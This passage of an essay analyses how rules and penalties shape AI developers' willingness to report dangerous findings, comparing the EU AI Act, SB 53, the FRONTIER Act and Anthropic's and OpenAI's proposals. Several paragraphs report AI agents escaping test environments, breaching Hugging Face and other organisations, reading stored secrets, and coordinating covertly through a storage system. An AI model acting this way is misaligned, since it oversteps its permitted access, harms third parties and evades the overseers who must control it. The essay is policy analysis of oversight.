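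The discovery score also gives finders an incentive, because a bypass scores lower if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential than if the reporter publishes it. If the response depended on the total score, a researcher who wanted to avoid a shutdown could tell the developer privately, and the developer would have a reason to treat such researchers well. The public would hear less, and other developers whose models have the same weakness might hear less too.

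A finished scale would not have limited what the government could do in June. Anthropic proposed to use the scale to decide how it would respond to bypasses, with immediate countermeasures for the most severe, but a government could still suspend a model over a bypass with a low score. The government would then have to disagree openly with the rating, which might help if outsiders had produced it.

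Neither version was a settled standard by late 2026. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on its system in the meantime. Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the second. Both documents cover only bypasses, in which a person gets around a model's safeguards. They would not apply to an agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test without anyone trying to misuse it, as OpenAI's agents did that July.

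### When OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face on the weekend of 11 July 2026. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

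Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The programmer Simon Willison summarised OpenAI's later account in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on the day of the disclosure, apparently without suspecting its own agents. On 19 July it discovered that agents had attacked one of its internal systems and began cancelling the credentials they had taken. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

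OpenAI announced its role the following day, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* measures the delay from the intrusion instead. By OpenAI's account, nearly all of that time passed before it understood what had happened, so the delay was mostly due to slow detection, as with the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police.

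OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents used Artifactory, a system for storing software, to communicate with one another in May. In early July, agents compromised the same system and caused an outage. OpenAI therefore had warning signs before the Hugging Face breach but did not act on them in time to prevent it. A larger penalty for concealment would have done little to change this, because OpenAI first had to recognise that it had a dangerous finding.

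Once OpenAI knew, it had little choice but to disclose. Hugging Face had told the public and the police, and it held the evidence of the attack on its own servers. OpenAI's quick admission therefore doesn't show how it would treat a finding that nobody else could see.

OpenAI had more control over how much detail it released. Three days after the admission, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), industry executives were pressing it to explain how the attack had happened, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. It published a 37-page report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published a 91-page analysis the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.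 That period includes many of the key events, but not the warning signs in May or the days when OpenAI worked out what its agents had done.

### Disclosures after Hugging Face

Other developers soon disclosed incidents of their own. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Meta also said that its models had hacked real-world systems during tests before release, according to Axios. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported that in September Anthropic disclosed another case and Reuters reported one that OpenAI had not announced.

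| Developer and incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| OpenAI: German website | By early September | While dealing with the Hugging Face breach | Reuters report in September |
| Anthropic: three organisations | In tests going back to April | By 30 July | The public on 30 July |
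| Anthropic: a further external system | By early September | By early September | The public in September |
| Meta: real-world systems | During tests before release | By late August | The public within weeks of the Hugging Face attack |

Anthropic disclosed the three breaches nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests that one company's exposure can lead others to come forward. Developers may have gone back through their own test logs and found incidents they had missed. They may have expected journalists and officials to start looking, making discovery more likely. Disclosure may also have become less embarrassing once a rival had admitted something worse. Each of these would encourage reporting without any change in the restriction, and the dates alone don't show which of them occurred.

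The German website case suggests the opposite. Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked the site and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, and that OpenAI officials kept the incident secret while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Of the 2026 cases, this one comes closest to showing that the consequences of one disclosure made a company less open about the next. But the evidence is a single news report about the company's internal decisions. Officials may have wanted to avoid more criticism, or they may have been too busy with the first investigation to finish a second.

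Official inquiries followed the summer's incidents. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Reuters reported at the end of that month that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. According to Axios, though, the commission had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so the disclosure can't have prompted that inquiry. Developers might still see both inquiries as consequences of being candid.

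### Whether the consequences made developers more open

Anthropic's behaviour after the Fable 5 suspension at first seems to contradict the idea that severe restrictions discourage disclosure. After facing the harshest restriction any government had placed on a frontier model, the company promised to tell the government more. It said it would notify officials when it found significant bypasses or patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it built in response and send them its threat reports before publication.

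The source who complained to Axios about Anthropic's lack of seriousness offers one explanation for the suspension. If the government suspended the models because Anthropic had brushed the finding aside, the suspension was partly a penalty for not cooperating, like the sanctions at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. Such a penalty encourages developers to report early and look concerned. President Trump later said that Amodei had "responded very responsibly", as quoted in Jacobs's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. If developers instead concluded that any bypass could lead to a suspension, whatever their attitude, they would have a reason to keep bypasses quiet.

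On the night of the shutdown, Albergotti (2026) reasoned in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that if the order was actual policy and not retribution, other developers would face it too, and frontier models would become unprofitable to build. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the order amounted to a licensing regime and that companies "will not screw with the White House". If so, companies would obey officials' demands, but they might still not volunteer findings that officials don't know about.

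Anthropic's promise also leaves room for judgement, because it covers only "significant" bypasses. The company had described Amazon's finding as minor and said it revealed no abilities unique to Mythos. By that assessment, the finding that led to the suspension might not have required Anthropic to notify the government.

The company also had commercial reasons to improve relations with the administration. It had filed to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration or the risk of another shutdown could hinder the sale. A developer with no share sale planned might have reacted differently to the same restriction.

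The summer's breaches led to a more useful offer. In September Amodei proposed that developers host permanent outside evaluators with the kind of access employees have, partly to document similar incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Such evaluators would make outsiders more likely to learn of anything the developer finds, including results its managers would prefer to interpret leniently. Both developers volunteered while preparing to sell shares, when a bad finding could be especially expensive. How much difference the evaluators make will depend on whether they may tell the government what they see without the company's permission.

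The 2026 cases can't show how often developers conceal findings, because only incidents that became known can be counted. The victim of the Hugging Face breach noticed it, someone outside the company found the Fable 5 bypass, and the German website became public because Reuters learned about it. If a developer discovered a dangerous capability in a test and never mentioned it, there would be no comparable trace. The severity of the restriction should matter most for this kind of finding.

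## Rules and proposals for AI, compared by what a report sets off

How much a developer loses by reporting a danger it found in private depends largely on the powers of whoever acts on the report. California's emergency-services office receives reports but can't stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary could stop one. Anthropic has offered lawmakers a draft bill that would leave that decision to a judge. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law on 30 November 2026, the same day OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*.

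| Law or proposal | What developers report | Restriction that can follow | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Safety measures; restriction, withdrawal or recall from the EU market | European Commission | No fixed term; the Commission can accept binding commitments instead |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | None under this law | – | – |
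| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | None that follows from the report itself | – | – |
| US order of June 2026 | Nothing; they may submit models for review | None, as taking part is voluntary | – | Review lasts 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Suspension of, or limits on, development, deployment or internal use | Commerce Secretary | The order rests on an imminent catastrophic risk |
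| Anthropic's draft bill | Critical safety incidents | Suspension | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | When the court lifts its order |
| Amodei's principles | Risk assessments and serious incidents | A longer waiting period; a block on training, internal use or release | A government agency | The wait ends on a set date unless extended; a block ends when the model meets the requirements |
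| OpenAI's principles | Evidence of capability and safeguards | No progress past a capability threshold | Not specified | When the developer shows that its safeguards are adequate |

### Laws already in force

The EU AI Act comes closest to an escalation ladder. The Commission's AI Office can first ask a developer for documents. If these don't answer its questions, it can evaluate the model, and the developer has to give it access. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the EU as a whole, the Commission can demand safety measures or make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission demands any of these steps, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers commitments. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the case.

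A developer that reports to the AI Office can therefore expect several milder steps before it loses access to the European market, and it can shorten the process by offering a fix. Even after a recall, it could still sell the model elsewhere.

The penalty is also much larger than under the American state laws. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its duties or supplying misleading information. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion. If the probability of discovery is 0.2, the reporting condition holds for restrictions that cost up to $300 million, compared with $250,000 under California's $1 million fine.

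However, the Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so an alarming test result doesn't count. A code of practice covers part of this gap. Developers that signed it give the AI Office a report on each model's risks, normally before release, and report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. A company that found a danger in a model it never meant to sell in Europe would probably still not have to report it.

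California's Office of Emergency Services can pass reports on to other agencies, including federal ones, but it has no power over the model. If nothing else happened after a report, the developer would face little beyond embarrassment and legal exposure, and even a small penalty for not reporting might be enough to get it to report. But a developer has to consider where the report might go next. If it sees a 5% chance that federal officials will respond with a halt that costs it $1 billion, reporting has an expected cost of $50 million. That is 200 times what California's fine can offset if a concealed finding has a 20% chance of being discovered.

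New York's fines are similar, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315. A federal act may soon matter more in all three states, because both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would displace their frontier AI laws (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

The federal government's review of frontier models is voluntary. In the first week of June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit these models for a 30-day review. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), written by the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, called the order an important step but asked whether the law could keep up. Developers can decline the review without breaking any rule, so there is no penalty for concealment. Companies that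 expect reviewers to find something serious have the most reason to decline, especially since the government used powers outside the order to suspend Fable 5 within days.

### Bills that would let officials stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would put such a power into law. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could act on a written finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

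The bill's tiers are based on the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office. A large company therefore can't move into a lower tier by playing down what it found, but it can still hope that a milder description will keep the Secretary from acting.

The bill would bring more findings to the government than California's law does. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which don't require any harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The bill also shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, from 15 days in an earlier draft by the same sponsors.

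Because the emergency power covers only imminent catastrophes, most reports would probably trigger no restrictions. Suppose a developer with an ordinary incident sees a 5% chance that reporting it will lead to a $1 billion suspension. The expected cost of reporting is $50 million, and if a concealed incident has a 20% chance of being discovered, a $200 million penalty is enough to make the developer report. A developer that has watched its model plan an attack on a power grid might put the chance of suspension at 80%, which raises the required penalty to $3.2 billion. The high threshold therefore encourages developers to disclose nearly everything except the findings that Congress would create the power to address.

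The bill relies more on outsiders for those findings. It would require annual audits and create a licensing scheme for auditing firms. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that emergency orders would apply to models that a developer uses only internally. An annual audit could still miss a model that a company trains and replaces between audits.

In June, before the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for federal legal authority to "block or deter" deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Civil penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Unlike a fixed $1 million penalty, one linked to revenue grows with the developer. Raising the penalty for repeat violations helps less, because a company may need to conceal only one very serious finding, and it would pay the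 lowest rate for it.

The draft bill that leaked in October made the power to block much harder to use. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed the same limits of $1 billion or 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other department could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

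The judge would also have to consider how much an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model in use. Weighing the developer's losses helps disclosure, because a company that would lose the most from a halt becomes the least likely to face one. But those losses don't measure the model's danger, so the judge could spare a model because it earns a lot of money.

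Hashim's other main criticism is that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. If he is right, the draft would reduce both the expected restriction and the chance that concealed findings are discovered, and the lower chance of discovery could matter more. Suppose that under strict rules a report carries a 50% chance of a $1 billion halt, and good auditors would discover 40% of concealed findings. The penalty for concealment would have to be $750 million. With a judge and weak auditors, the chance of a halt might fall to 10% and the chance of discovery to 10%. Reporting would then cost $100 million on average instead of $500 million, but the penalty would have to rise to $900 million.

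Bullock viewed the draft as a whole more favorably. In comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called it pretty reasonable and found its rules on auditors' access to information better than those in the FRONTIER Act. He thought that even someone who took safety seriously might want a weaker emergency power if they didn't trust the president to use it responsibly. That worry is realistic after what happened to Fable 5. A developer that fears retaliation expects any report to do it more harm, and review by a judge who must hear both sides would reduce that expected harm. But the review would take time, which matters if a model is already attacking something.

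Other proposals differ more widely in what a report would trigger. According to PYMNTS, Senator Jerry Moran planned a bill limited to incident reporting because he thought it could pass more quickly on its own. Reports under such a law would trigger no restrictions, so developers should report more, but protection would have to come from other powers. At the opposite extreme, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A company that discovered it had built such a system and disclosed it would lose the system permanently. Hardly any fine for hiding it could outweigh that loss, so enforcement would have to rely on inspectors or on employees who come forward.

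### A waiting period for every much more capable model

Amodei's fourth principle covers recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A developer that has trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to make future frontier models more capable. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the rule would have narrow exceptions for safety and compliance work. The developer could still sell the model during the wait, so the rule would mainly slow its research.

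Like any waiting period, this one would apply whether or not the developer had found a danger. If each 30 days without the new model's help costs the developer $100 million, a 90-day wait costs $300 million with or without a report. If a report has no other consequences, the reporting condition holds even with no penalty and no chance of discovery.

The same wait means developers give up less by testing a new model. They normally have to choose between testing it and using it to develop the next one, but they can't use it that way during the wait. A bad result also adds no delay, so they have less reason to avoid looking for one.

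The agency's power to extend the wait restores the disincentive to report. If reporting a danger leads to another 90 days, it costs the developer $300 million more than staying silent. With a 0.2 probability of discovery, the penalty for concealment then has to reach $1.2 billion to deter it. The other principles contain a stronger disincentive. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. If a report leads to a block that costs the developer a further $1 billion, the penalty has to reach $4 billion, the same as without a waiting period.

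This blocking power would be broader than those in the two bills. Under the fifth principle, an agency would set capability thresholds with matching safety and security requirements, and could block any model that passed a threshold without meeting its requirements. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that outlines the principles in detail, notes that this power would not be limited to models that present an imminent risk. Developers would therefore have reason to worry about many more kinds of findings.

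Amodei says decisions to block should follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive judgements. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports giving the government the power to block but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while risk assessment is so immature. With a clear procedure, a developer would at least know who decides and how long the decision takes, but not how the agency will read an ambiguous test result, which may be what the developer most wants to know before reporting one.

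Amodei's third principle could restore some of the lost incentive, because it requires developers to host evaluators with roughly the access that employees have. If evaluators raised the discovery probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the penalty needed to offset a 90-day extension would fall from $1.2 billion to $75 million. The effect depends on what the evaluators get to see. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz believes neither has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

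An agency could also treat reported dangers more leniently than those it discovers itself. Suppose a danger that the developer reports adds 60 days to the wait and costs it $200 million, while one that an evaluator finds first adds 180 days and costs $600 million. Reporting is then cheaper whenever the chance of discovery exceeds one third, even without a fine. But some dangers take 180 days to fix no matter how the agency learns of them.

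Developers might still avoid the wait itself by understating how much better a new model is. Whether its capabilities are "significantly greater" is a matter of judgement, and calling it a minor update would save $300 million in the example. If the company had released the model, customers and independent testers would soon notice the understatement. A model used only by the company's own researchers would be easier to misdescribe, and the rule most needs to cover such models.

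It is also uncertain how much protection the wait would provide. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models how AI development might speed up. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates have very wide margins of error, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Lifland likes the approach but wants a longer period. A longer universal wait is a fairly good way to add protection without discouraging disclosure, because it would delay honest and dishonest developers equally, though it would also delay developers of harmless models.

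Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. A model Anthropic considers safe for internal use can still help with security and safety research, according to Mynavi News. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it were kept up throughout the period of rapid progress.

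By the same calculation, 14 days would cost a developer about $47 million. Only Anthropic bears this cost, while its rivals use their new models at once, so the trial hurts its competitive position more than a law with the same period would. The trial may show whether researchers can work around such a delay and what they learn about a model in two weeks. It can't show much about disclosure, because no agency can extend the period when Anthropic finds something. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a programmer, adds that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as exempt safety work and which as capability research.

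Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches found that, in the October filing for its share sale, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement in such a document carries legal risk, so investor-protection law may deter some concealment at listed developers where AI law does not. But it covers what matters to shareholders, and a danger to the public may not affect the share price until it causes harm.

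### OpenAI's thresholds and Sacks's objection

OpenAI's principles would move the burden of proof to developers. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise over time. The second, as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

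Under most of the rules above, a developer that runs no tests has nothing to report and can carry on, but OpenAI's second principle would require it to stop at the threshold until it had evidence to show. That gives the developer a strong reason to test, without a regulator having to prove that it tested too little. The developer could still run ten tests and submit only the eight that went well, so someone would have to see the full record of tests.

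A threshold based on general ability, such as the perplexity scores that OpenAI favours, takes effect without anyone finding a danger. A developer therefore can't stay below it by declining to look for dangerous skills, although it could still calculate the score in a way that makes the model look less capable.

UA.News notes that OpenAI's plan gives government no defined role and names no sanction for a company that breaks the rules. A developer that concealed a finding would then risk only damage to its reputation. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind their competitors, and said that its own pause in September came at a "real competitive cost". If all its rivals stopped at the same threshold, a developer would lose much less business by admitting that its safeguards were inadequate, but the plan has no way to make them stop.

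David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, objected to legislative text circulated by Anthropic's lobbyists that defined frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). Leading models use about 100 times as many. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes him as saying that a start-up which adapts an open model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". He argued that large companies could absorb the expense more easily, which EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) describes as a matter of fixed costs.

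Audits and paperwork that cost $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in annual revenue and 20% at a company with $100 million. However, Anthropic's June framework would exempt any company with no more than $500 million in AI-related revenue and no more than $1 billion in spending on AI research. If lawmakers kept this exemption, it would spare nearly all start-ups.

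A fixed cost doesn't discourage a developer from reporting, because the developer pays it whether or not it reports. The cost has more effect on which developers stay in the market. In Rablen and Samuel's model of self-reporting, firms took less care when the market was concentrated enough, so rules that drive out small developers could weaken safety without reducing the number of reports. A small company might also keep its model just below the threshold, where it has no duty to report.

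### Protecting those who report

Lawmakers can also keep the restriction as it is and remove other deterrents to reporting. Confidentiality limits the damage to a developer's reputation. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and EU officials must protect trade secrets they receive. At a discovery probability of 0.2, preventing $100 million of reputational damage encourages disclosure as much as adding $500 million to the concealment penalty. But secrecy keeps the warning from users and other developers, unless the regulator passes on a version without the company's name. Amodei would make serious incidents public, while the most sensitive material could go only to evaluators and regulators.

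Even if the report is kept confidential from the public, a court may still be able to order its release. Amodei insists that complying with AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, with good reason, since victims need a way to recover their losses. A narrower protection would keep the company liable for the harm but prevent plaintiffs from using its report as evidence. Similarly, under American aviation law, neither side in a suit for damages after a crash can use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, though both can gather their own evidence.

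*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes lower penalties for companies that promptly disclose and correct a problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency already does this. A company generally has 21 days after discovering a violation to disclose it and 60 days to correct it. If it meets these and other conditions, the agency waives the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation, but can still recover what the company saved by breaking the law.

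The discount works well when the fine is the largest cost. Suppose a failed safeguard breaks a rule that carries a $300 million fine, and repairing it costs $50 million. Without a discount, reporting costs $350 million, and if the chance of discovery is 20%, the regulator needs a separate $1.4 billion penalty for concealment to make silence as expensive as reporting. If the regulator waives the fine for companies that come forward, reporting costs $50 million and silence costs $70 million on average, so no concealment penalty is needed. If the same failure also triggers a halt that costs $1 billion, the waiver reduces the necessary penalty from $5.4 billion to $3.9 billion, which is still more than three times the maximum EU fine in the earlier example. A developer that doesn't know how to correct the danger wouldn't qualify for the discount.

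The third protection is to separate the people who receive reports from those who assign blame. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and studies the reports for hazards. NASA doesn't license pilots, so they have less to fear from telling it the truth. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does license them, generally imposes no fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

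An independent body could collect near misses from AI developers and their staff in the same way. Removing names would hide less than it does among many thousands of pilots, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a description of the model might identify the company. The larger difficulty is whether to tell the regulator when a report describes a model that is still dangerous. The body would have to choose between exposing the developer to a possible halt and leaving the public at risk. Keeping reports separate from blame therefore works better for past incidents than for continuing dangers.

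Protection from punishment may suit employees better than companies. An engineer who reports a weakened test fears dismissal or a lawsuit, and a rule against punishing that engineer removes most of the personal risk, even if the company's model is then halted. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* lists whistleblower protection among the draft's requirements, and California already has its own. The more employees feel safe reporting, the riskier it is for a company to conceal a finding.

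### No worked-out plan to pay halted developers

Nobody appears to have worked out a proposal to compensate or insure AI developers for losses from a halt. The earlier arithmetic suggested a payment of about $800 million for a $1 billion halt when discovery is unlikely, but no bill discussed here creates a fund, names who would contribute or explains how to measure the loss. Trout and colleagues' insurance plan would cover damage from AI disasters, not losses from a halt. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would consider the developer's losses when deciding whether to order a halt, but would have no specific way to compensate the developer afterwards.

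Existing law offers developers little compensation for a halted model. In 1928 the US Supreme Court let Virginia destroy red cedars that carried a disease of apple trees without paying the owners for them. A developer that sued after losing the use of a dangerous model might well be refused compensation too. Insurance against lost business usually pays only after physical damage, which halting a model doesn't cause. An insurer could write a special policy, but it would need to estimate how often governments halt models and for how long, and so far there is little evidence beyond the 18 days that Fable 5 spent offline.
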